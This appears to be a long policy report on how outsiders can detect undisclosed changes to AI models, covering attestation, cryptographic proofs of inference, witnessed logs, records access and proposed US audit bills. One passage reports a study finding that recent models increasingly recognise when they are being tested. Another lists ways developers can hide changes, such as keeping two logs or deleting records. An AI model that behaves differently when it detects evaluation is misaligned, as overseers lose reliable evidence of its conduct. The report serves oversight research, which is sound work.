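Attestation uses the server's hardware to identify its software. A security chip hashes the software as it starts and signs the result with a key that the operator cannot extract. The user's device first sends a random number, which the chip includes in the signed message, so the operator cannot reuse an old reply.

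Apple combines attestation with a public log in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It publishes hashes of the server software in an append-only log, and a user's device sends data only to servers whose attested software appears there. Apple can still update the software, but it has to log the new version before anyone's device will use it, much as browsers require certificates to be publicly logged before accepting them.

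Attestation covers only what the chip hashes. If a server fetches its system prompt from elsewhere after starting, the operator can edit the prompt without changing the attested hash. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which in Apple's case is the operator too.

### Proving which model produced an answer

With verifiable inference, users do not need to trust a chip, because the service sends mathematical evidence along with its answer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that fixes the weights without revealing them. In the notation of *Sable* (2026), the evidence must establish that

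y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the answer, F the model's calculation, W the committed weights, x the prompt and r a random seed that the server did not choose. If the server could choose the seed, it could try many and send whichever answer suited it.

Commercial services do not fit this formula exactly, because rounding varies in their calculations and one changed token alters everything after it. *Sable* therefore concerns "bit-exact" inference, in which the same inputs always give the same output. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to work with the arithmetic that services already use. Its proofs would establish that only a small share of the calculation fell outside a rounding tolerance and only a small share of tokens broke the sampling rule. The commitment would also cover number formats and hidden prompts, so a provider that secretly compressed its model or edited its system prompt should be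 unable to produce a valid proof, although deviations below the limits would still pass.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation these proofs require. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the service commits to its whole calculation, then proves only a sample of the model's layers. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) accepts a higher chance of missing a false answer in exchange for speed. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme that customers can check without a powerful graphics chip. *VeriLLM* (2025) uses a network of computers that check one another's work.

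| Method | Model | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier full proofs, cited in *Sable* | Up to 13 billion parameters | Under 15 minutes per answer |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 95 to 99 seconds per proof, which can cover many requests |
| Anchuri and colleagues | Not comparable | Milliseconds, where full proofs take minutes |
| Baser and colleagues | LLaMA2 | 0.97% extra time for the service, 0.12% for the customer |
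| *VeriLLM* | 7 billion parameters | 0.78% of inference time on average |

The figures come from different set-ups with different guarantees, so they are not a ranking. *VeriLLM* also attributes 3.5% of a typical request's total time to verification, more than four times the average it reports.

Weaker proofs can still be useful for auditing because an investigator can check many answers. If one check catches a substituted answer 10% of the time, 50 independent checks of substituted answers have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of catching at least one. If the provider substitutes only one answer in a hundred, each check of a random answer detects a substitution 0.1% of the time, and the investigator needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of detection.

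Even a perfect proof applies only to the committed model. The safety evaluation must record the same commitment to link the evaluated model to the served one.

### Missing and false entries

A tamper-evident log protects only what someone chose to record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, guarantees the integrity of the events it records but explicitly does not aim to ensure that every event reaches the recorder. If an engineer loosens a safety filter on a server that is not connected to the log, the log will still pass every cryptographic check.

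A false entry can also pass a hash check. A company might halve the inference budget and record the change as a "bug fix", and the hash would prove only that the entry existed by a certain date. Police officers can likewise type false reasons into camera audit logs.

Certificate Transparency deals with omissions by making an unlogged certificate nearly useless, since browsers reject it. Most software that calls an AI service accepts whatever answer comes back, so an AI developer loses nothing by leaving a change out of the log. Regulators or large customers could require a numbered, signed entry every day, even if it says only "no change". A missing day would be obvious, and a developer that wanted to hide an update would have to sign a false statement.

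### Different logs for different readers

A dishonest log-keeper can also maintain two logs, which Laurie and colleagues acknowledge could defeat the checks in their design. An AI developer might show a regulator a log recording that it relaxed a filter on 10 May, and show customers a log without that entry. Each log would have its own root, and its proofs would verify for anyone who had received that root.

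The two groups can expose this by comparing roots. If the log-keeper has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, it cannot plausibly blame a reader's copying error. But a software fault or a stolen key could still be the cause, so the discrepancy needs investigation.

Customers and regulators seldom check whether they have been shown the same log, but independent witnesses can do it for them. Each witness stores the last root it signed, and signs a new one only after checking that the log has had entries added but none changed or removed. Readers reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures. With five witnesses and a requirement of four signatures, two conflicting roots would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both. Requiring all five signatures would be safer, but a fault at one witness could then prevent new roots from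 being accepted.

Some AI audit systems do not yet let readers check whether they all received the same log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a log for decisions made under a company's AI policies, and measures whether decisions the system has acknowledged survive a crash. The keys for checking the log are held outside it, but the log has no witnesses and no public service through which readers could compare what they received.

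Witnesses see only hashes, so they cannot notice that a change is missing from the log, but outside records can reveal the omission. Suppose a customer's daily tests show that a service's answers shifted on 16 April, but the log has no entry for that week. With an ordinary changelog, the company could add a backdated entry in May, and nobody could easily prove that it was new. In a witnessed log, the entry would come after roots that witnesses had signed in April, which would show that it was added late. The investigator would still have to find out whether the company had left out a change or whether the shift came from something the log was never meant to cover, such as new chips at the hosting provider.

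## Which changes leave no outside record, and which can be hidden?

An outside record can expose a change missing from a company's log only if the change left a trace outside the company. Some changes leave none for months, and no statistical method can make up for a missing trace. Developers can also hide changes that would normally be visible, though this usually has drawbacks for them and may create new witnesses.

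### Models that only the developer uses

When a developer uses a model only for its own work, no customers store the model's answers and no analytics firm counts its visitors. OpenAI's agents on the German wiki were an exception because they wrote to other people's websites. Most of what outsiders know about internal use comes from the developers.

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published figures on its research agents in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at OpenAI's customer prices, 62% more than in September. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad...* (2026) adds that each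 researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May.

No permit, contract or traffic estimate would have revealed this very large change in deployment. The agents may have used more electricity, but a power meter reading would not show whether it went to agents, a training run or customers' questions. Outsiders know the figures only because OpenAI published them. In the first report of the series, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company argued that the public needs to understand how AI drives research inside the labs. In November it called for a legal duty to report such indicators.

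Outsiders cannot easily check OpenAI's figures. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. If researchers learned to delegate easier tasks, the success rate would rise even with the same model.

METR had unusually deep access when it studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with otherwise normal progress, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Someone with accurate test records for every public release could therefore still have missed the acceleration. Anthropic also redacted some of METR's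 key findings from the public version.

A decision to stop training is just as hard to observe. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic later postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. Power records would probably not show whether a run was postponed, because the company can use the chips for something else.

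One partial check is the share prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, which had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The prospectus is not independent evidence, but a false statement in it carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something.

### Better methods on the same chips

Developers can also make models more capable without adding hardware. OpenAI's pretraining results are one example, although they do not isolate the effect of better methods.

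During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers measure its success by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

loss = average of −log(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, in text kept out of its training. A lower loss means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced major results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

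Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR's analysis of these data, fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has since estimated that the loss fell four to ten times as fast, depending on how one fits the trend.

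The measurements have weaknesses. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and notes that the test used little text. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which could affect a per-token average. Microsoft tested one of its own models on the same text, but needed OpenAI's permission to do so.

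Nothing in these results implies a matching jump in chips or electricity. What a training run achieves depends roughly on a product:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency of the method

Power and chip records provide evidence only about physical compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, collects three estimates of how quickly methods improve, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive. They imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At eight months, efficiency rises by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. A 100-megawatt site that performs 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days could, a year later, use the same chips, cooling towers and amount of electricity to match a run that would previously have needed 4.5 × 10^26 operations.

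OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, so hardware probably did contribute. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that two years of research produced results at once, and that OpenAI could apply them using computing capacity left over from failed attempts to train larger models. gw presents this as the default explanation but does not claim to have proved it. If it is right, permits and chip sales could have shown the capacity long before the models improved, and an investigator looking for new equipment in February 2026 might have found nothing unusual.

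Pretraining loss can also fail to reflect large gains in capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a summary of Kaplan's post. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. This training also needs compute, but a developer can run it on chips it already has.

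Legal thresholds based on compute can miss improvements for the same reason. Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the level at which California's rules for frontier models begin to apply.

Once a developer releases an improved model, anyone can test it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. Such tests show that models have improved, but the developer may have made the improvement internally months earlier.

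### Open-weight models on private machines

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without contacting the developer again. The download may leave an entry in a website's log, but the same file could then run on a thousand machines or on none. The user can also retrain the model, remove its safeguards or connect it to new tools without changing the published version.

Physical records, such as power use, hardly help to detect hidden changes. With numbers stored in eight bits, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 70 gigabytes, so a single server can run it. If that server has eight chips that each need 1.4 kilowatts, and the site's overhead multiplies power use by 1.25, running it takes 14 kilowatts, or about 0.014% of the power of a 100-megawatt data centre.

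*Verifying International Agreements on AI* excludes small-scale private use of a model. Its methods apply to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller projects. An investigator may still learn about private use from an invoice, a job advertisement, an employee or text that the model wrote. These traces depend on what the user does with the model, and someone who keeps the output private may leave none.

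### What hiding costs

A developer can make a large project less conspicuous by dividing it among several sites or renting capacity through another firm. Each site then looks smaller, and a host's records may list only the intermediary. But training across distant sites is harder to coordinate, and intermediaries charge fees. Each additional landlord, utility and supplier also has its own invoices, and more employees know about the work. Dividing the project does not reduce the total number of chips, so comparing chip sales with declared capacity might still reveal a gap, though this comparison is too imprecise to reveal a small project.

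Deleting records takes less effort, and it often happens for innocent reasons, such as storage costs or privacy rules. An outsider who requests an expired log cannot tell from its absence why the company deleted it. The company also loses evidence it may need. OpenAI's security team documented the Medicare breach up to 54 days after it happened, while reviewing old agent runs. If OpenAI had kept those runs for only 30 days, it might never have discovered the breach. Customers and suppliers may still hold copies of deleted records, and a suddenly shortened retention period would itself deserve an explanation.

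Companies can also tune a system to tests that outsiders are known to run, though a customer who compares ordinary answers could expose and embarrass them. Outsiders can check for such tuning by asking new questions of similar difficulty. Suppose a service answers 92% of 200 familiar questions correctly, but only 78% of 200 new ones. The gap of 14 percentage points is about four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The gap does not prove deliberate tuning, because published questions often end up in training data by accident and the new questions may be harder than they seem.

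Models can react to being tested even when nobody has tuned them to. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to examine 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of what they can do. They found that recent models could increasingly tell the two types apart, often by noticing that an environment looked fake or that a task was a trap. Good behaviour in a test that a model can recognise is therefore weaker evidence that it behaves well elsewhere.

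A well-known measure can also change what developers work on. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining loss would encourage labs to get more out of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had lower pretraining loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, so such a limit would have stopped the less capable model first.

### How much should silence reassure?

If a search finds no discrepancy, suspicion should fall by an amount that depends on how likely the search was to find a real change. Bayes' theorem gives

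odds after = odds before × (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a search has a 5% false-alarm rate. If it detects 80% of undisclosed changes, finding nothing multiplies the odds that one occurred by 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. If it detects only 10%, the factor is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, so the odds barely change.

| Probability of a change before the search | After silence, 80% detection | After silence, 10% detection |
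|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 5% | 19% |
| 50% | 17% | 49% |

About 29 weaker searches that find nothing would lower suspicion as much as one stronger search that finds nothing, but only if the 29 were independent. If they all relied on power records, they could all miss a better training method for the same reason. A search that never took place, for example because the records had expired, has a factor of 1 and should not lower suspicion.

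The detection rate has to be the rate for the particular change under suspicion. Nobody has measured these rates for AI, so the following ratings are rough judgements:

| Change | Likely visibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New large data centre | High | Construction, cooling and power supply leave separate records |
| New weights behind a public service | High, if someone tests regularly | Customers can store and compare answers |
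| New government use | Medium | Contracts and logs may exist, but often only on request |
| Shift from serving customers to training at one site | Low | Total power may stay the same, and detailed readings are confidential |
| Better training method on the same chips | Very low until release | Physical records do not measure efficiency |
| More internal use of agents | Very low | The developer holds nearly all the records |
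| Open-weight model on a private machine | Very low | One server is enough, and the developer receives no report |

When a good test for visible changes finds nothing, the probability of an invisible change can rise slightly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer has secretly replaced a public model, a 10% chance that it has secretly expanded internal use, and an 80% chance that it has done neither. A test of the public service detects 80% of replacements, cannot detect internal use, and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the test finds nothing, the probability of a replacement falls to 2.3%, but the probability of expanded internal use rises to 10.9%.

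## Who may combine the records, and what should follow a mismatch?

Different parties often hold different pieces of evidence of an undisclosed change. A utility knows how much power a site draws, a regulator has the developer's confidential reports, and customers have saved answers from the system. Comparing these records requires lawful access to at least two of them, and getting an explanation for a mismatch also requires a way to make the company reply.

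### Regulators, auditors, researchers and journalists

| Checker | Records within reach | Independence | Power to compel answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Confidential reports, company documents, sometimes other agencies' files | Independent of the company, but open to political pressure | Orders and fines, within its remit |
| Contracted auditor | Whatever the contract covers, often including internal logs | Limited, since the company usually chooses and pays | None, but can refuse to approve |
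| Researcher | Service responses, permits, archives, data that companies agree to share | High, unless the work depends on negotiated access | None |
| Journalist | Public files, records requests, leaks, interviews | High | None over companies, apart from publicity |

Regulators have the strongest powers, but each oversees only part of what a company does. Mississippi's environment department could ask xAI about its turbines but had no reason to ask what the chips were calculating. Researchers and journalists can investigate any subject. Outside researchers traced OpenAI's agents before the company had mentioned them, but they could not make OpenAI say when it had found out.

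Auditors may see the most, but they also depend most on the company. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) warn in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a draft bill that Anthropic has shown to American lawmakers would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Auditors could then not be paid more for a favourable result, but those who hope to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient. That reason would be weaker if a regulator assigned the auditors or if companies had to change them every few years.

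Independent evaluators can still depend on AI companies for access. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* observes that METR, Apollo Research and Transluce rely on whatever access they can negotiate. A group that publishes an embarrassing mismatch may find it harder to negotiate access next time.

### Privacy, trade secrets and public-records law

People type personal details into chatbots, so access to usage records can invade their privacy, and combining records increases that risk. A conversation with the name removed may still identify a city employee if someone compares it with the council's calendar. Stein and colleagues suggest asking users to donate their conversations, or anonymising the data before analysis. Donation is less intrusive, but it produces a less representative sample because people who know they are sharing may differ from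 those who don't.

Trade secrecy is an obstacle even when the records contain no personal data. Figures on which industries and regions use a model could show competitors where to sell. But Stein and colleagues also caution that commercial interests have conflicted with public safety where governments have promised companies full confidentiality.

Public-records laws open some government files, but their exemptions can cover chatbot logs. When WITF requested Pennsylvania officials' ChatGPT logs, the governor's office argued that they were personal working notes or internal deliberations before a decision. The state's Office of Open Records largely agreed in January 2026. According to National Law Review, it treated certain individual, unshared conversations as personal working papers, but did not let the administration use that exemption to withhold all the conversations that staff had shared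 or reviewed in the state's pilot project. A media lawyer told WVIA that every chat is still presumed public unless the agency proves an exemption.

Pennsylvania's AI policy could widen the exemption. It allows employees to use generative AI only for drafts that a person reviews, and the governor's office defended its refusal by calling the chats "research and initial drafting". An employee who follows the policy may therefore produce only exempt records. The policy also requires a visible label on published text that AI helped to write, but outsiders can hardly check whether officials add one without seeing the logs.

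Under the federal Freedom of Information Act, a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it. No federal appeals court has yet applied this test to ChatGPT conversations in a reported decision. One ruled that automatically generated browser histories were not agency records, partly because the agencies had not used them. The case for treating a conversation as an agency record is stronger if an official used it to prepare a regulation, especially if the agency can export it.

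Records that only the AI provider holds are much harder to obtain, because the law generally does not require an agency to fetch private documents it never acquired. Public access can therefore depend on the agency's contract. An agency that buys a service with export and retention rights will probably have logs that people can request. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that create no records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight.

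### Terms of service and a safe harbour for testers

Testing a public service doesn't require a records request, but it may breach a contract. Of the six developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that restrict benchmarking, only Cohere forbids it explicitly. The other five, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, prohibit customers from using their services to build competing products, and the wording could plausibly cover benchmarking. The host Together AI also bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking", although it is open about numerical precision.

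In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic would treat a university the same way. But researchers cannot be sure they would keep their access, and losing it would stop them from extending a baseline that may have taken years to build.

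Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testers and compare it to existing rules in copyright, financial regulation and whistleblowing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* similarly proposes that Congress protect research on generative AI platforms, because companies do not test their models adequately after release.

A competitor could abuse the safe harbour by posing as a researcher and collecting answers to train a copy of the model. This is a serious objection to unlimited testing, but the tied-prompt method needs only 15 short answers per check to detect a change, far too few to copy a model. A law could protect small, regular tests automatically and require approval for large ones.

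The suggested conditions have their own problems. Requiring testers to have no commercial aim may exclude paid auditors and customers who want to check that a host is serving the model they bought. If testers must notify the company beforehand, the company can recognise their requests and treat them differently. Abraham and Bucknall mention notification "within a fixed disclosure window", which could allow notice after the test. Testers may also discover ways around a model's safeguards, and a delay before publication would give the company time to fix the safeguards.

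Testers would need protection from having their accounts closed as well as from lawsuits. These protections would not give them access to log probabilities, system prompts or routing rules.

### Matching two lists without revealing the rest

Two record keepers may be willing to compare their lists but not to exchange them. Suppose a regulator has confidential incident reports about model versions A, B and C, and a hosting company serves versions B, D and E. They want to find the version on both lists without revealing the regulator's other reports or the host's other models.

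The regulator and the host could exchange hashes of the version names, but either side could hash every known name and look for matches. Private set intersection avoids this by applying two secret keys, one held by each side. In a toy example, both sides use the same public number for each version. Each side raises its numbers to a secret power (3 for the regulator, 5 for the host), divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. They then exchange results and repeat the calculation on the numbers they receive.

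| List | Public numbers | After the owner's key | After both keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A = 2, B = 3, C = 4 | 8, 4, 18 | 16, 12, 3 |
| Host | B = 3, D = 6, E = 9 | 13, 2, 8 | 12, 8, 6 |

Version B becomes 12 on both lists because the order of the keys makes no difference:

(3^3)^5 = (3^5)^3 = 3^15, which leaves a remainder of 12

The host returns the regulator's numbers in their original order, so the regulator can see that the match is B. The regulator also sees the host's 8 and 6, but would need the host's key to turn them back into D and E. With numbers this small, it could find the key by trying every possibility. Real systems make that impractical by using numbers hundreds of digits long, or an equivalent method.

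Each side still learns the length of the other's list, and the regulator learns that the host serves B. If they repeat the comparison every week, a new match may reveal when the host added a model. A dishonest regulator could also list every version it has heard of and discover most of the host's catalogue. An independent body could prevent this by certifying each entry beforehand, or the two sides could agree on a maximum list length.

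The method finds only exact matches, so "OpenAI" and "OpenAI Public Sector LLC" would count as different unless both sides had agreed on a common identifier. It also does not stop either side from leaving entries out. It reveals what the two lists share, but an investigator often wants to know what is missing from one of them. If a chip seller had delivered to 40 sites and 37 matched a developer's declaration, the regulator would learn that three were undeclared, but would need further authority to find out which.

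### Linking use with incidents

Stein and colleagues argue that governments should routinely link several kinds of record, instead of waiting for suspicion. Their proposal, interconnected post-deployment monitoring, covers how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and the incidents and wider effects that follow. Model hosts usually have information about how models are built into products, and application developers usually have information about how people use them. Observers outside the companies are often better placed to record harm.

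In one of their examples, usage records might show that many employers screen job applications with the same few AI systems. A bias in one model could affect applicants at every employer that uses it, though each employer would see only its own cases. Usage records also help investigators interpret a rise in incidents. If reports increase from 20 to 30 a month while use grows by half, the rate of reports per use has not changed. If use has stayed the same, investigators have a reason to look for an update.

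The proposal would need one addition, a version code, to detect silent updates. Its preliminary list of data points includes use by sector and region, the purpose of requests, access to tools, refused requests and account closures. Without a version code, a government could see that harm had increased but could not easily connect the increase to a particular release.

Governments could begin with voluntary agreements, but these depend on companies' willingness to share data, and the companies that share the most may not be typical. Legislation would produce more complete records. Stein and colleagues point to Britain's statistics office, which can require businesses to answer surveys and also receives aggregated data from payment companies.

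They acknowledge several burdens besides privacy and commercial sensitivity. Someone has to pay for the monitoring, and independent monitors also need access. Details of incidents and misuse could help attackers. A duty to report misuse might discourage companies from looking for it, since detecting less would leave them less to report. Open-weight models run on private hardware are also a gap in the monitoring.

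These burdens seem modest for totals, such as monthly requests by sector, and much greater for chat logs. A government could therefore start with totals and request chat logs only when the totals suggest a specific problem.

### From a mismatch to a finding

Early responses to a mismatch should use few resources, stay private and be easy to reverse, because most first alarms may be false. Later responses can do more damage to a company, so they need stronger evidence.

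| Step | Evidence needed to take it | Protection for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Check the match | Any discrepancy | Nobody outside the team learns the company's name |
| Look for a time lag or different definitions | The records probably concern the same system | Wait until the slower record is due |
| Ask the company | The discrepancy persists without an obvious innocent cause | Private, neutral question with time to reply |
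| Run a targeted test | The reply is missing or does not fit the records | Method and threshold fixed in advance |
| Inspect | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of a specific duty | Limited scope, confidentiality, right to challenge |
| Publish a finding | A second, independent record supports it | Company's reply included, prompt correction of errors |
| Penalise | More likely than not for a civil fine; beyond reasonable doubt for a crime | Hearing, burden of proof on the authority, appeal |

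Journalists and researchers can take every step except inspection and punishment. They may also publish an important discrepancy earlier, as long as they describe it as unexplained and list the innocent explanations they have not ruled out.

In the earlier example, an alarm had a 25% chance of being true, which is ample reason to write to the company but far too low to justify accusing it. A second independent record raises the chance to 84%, but that means only that a change probably occurred, and the company may have had no duty to report it. If there is a 55% chance that such a change was reportable, the probability that the company broke the rule is 0.84 × 0.55, or about 46%.

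Writing to the company can also give it time to reverse a change or delete logs. Before sending the question, the investigator should therefore preserve the stored answers, archive the relevant pages and give a hash of the evidence to someone else. If there is a real danger that the company will destroy evidence, it makes sense to test before asking.

A company's failure to answer a researcher should count as only weak evidence of an undisclosed change, because companies have many ordinary reasons to ignore researchers' questions. If the law requires the company to answer a regulator, however, the regulator can penalise a refusal without claiming to have proved the original suspicion, much as the IAEA's board found North Korea in breach for denying access.

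The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, shows how a law could protect a company at the last stage. The July version would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days. The company could demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Because a reporting dispute is less urgent than these emergencies, there is even less reason to omit such protections.

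Random inspections would also protect innocent companies. If inspectors visited only suspects, news of a visit would itself damage a company. Random visits, like Denmark's random tax audits, remove much of that stigma. They also help measure how many violations record matching misses.

### Auditors and inspectors in December 2026

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September, promising to bring in outside auditors. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by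 the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both receive good reports after very different audits. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, told AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

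Three federal proposals would go further, but none is law:

| Proposal | Status | Who checks | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | House bill introduced in July; revision outlined on 19 November | Licensed private verifiers | Fines and emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill announced on 3 December | Independent verifiers | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards; power to block release |

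The July version of FRONTIER is the most specific about records. The largest developers would have to retain a verifier who could access unredacted materials and records at any time. Large developers would also undergo a yearly compliance audit and publish a redacted report. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set criteria for a "substantial" modification of a model, a decision that California leaves to each developer.

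Fathom, which supports the bill, likes the competition between verifiers and the government's power to revoke their licences. Another supporter, at the Carnegie Endowment, expects outside evaluation to give real insight into internal deployments, according to Capitol Releases. The Washington Examiner article argues that adequate safety tests don't exist yet and that a licensed industry would attract the money to develop them. That argument supports funding verifiers, but it is also a reason not to rely heavily on their first certificates.

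Critics disagree about whether FRONTIER demands too much or too little. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry objected to what one critic called an "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing duties in a predecessor bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the July bill an improvement that still needed critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026)). The July bill would have stopped states from adding certain duties. The November revision would keep more protective state laws, but its full text had not appeared by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

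*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls FRONTIER the least prescriptive of the three bills and SAFE AI the strongest. MONITOR would create a full licensing system, which its sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, presents as commonsense oversight of the most dangerous AI development. Whether MONITOR would catch later changes to an approved model depends on whether updates need a new approval.

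Under SAFE AI, government evaluators would test models before public deployment and also before internal deployment, which leaves almost no outside record. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of its sponsors, argues that no industry should police itself (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Hashim and colleagues consider delay the proposal's biggest problem, since most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

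Staffing could be another problem. Commenting on a different framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that compulsory government evaluation is effective only if the agency can keep up with every release. Stationing evaluators inside each company would require even more staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed embedded evaluators, with "employee-like access". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that critics found his wider plan too weak to stop the most dangerous advances.

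All these bills face political resistance. In September Trump said existing powers were adequate, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. Illinois has already adopted yearly independent audits, but they don't begin until 2028 (Tam, in *United States*).

As their sponsors and Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three federal proposals would give checkers a right to obtain records from utilities, chip sellers, cloud hosts or customers. Related proposals also focus on the developer. A bill described by Rep. Whitesides's office would let federal evaluators request internal figures on how much AI research runs without human review. The Senate talks in September were about a power to request evidence from developers and send government auditors to test their products.

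A FRONTIER verifier could probably read the developer's copy of an electricity bill or a hosting invoice, but that copy would come from the developer. Financial auditors avoid this problem by writing directly to a client's bank, with the client's permission, to confirm the balance. AI companies could likewise authorise their utilities, chip suppliers and cloud hosts to answer the auditor's questions. The six signatories of the White House accord could include this authorisation in the contracts they are due to sign by 31 December, without waiting for Congress.
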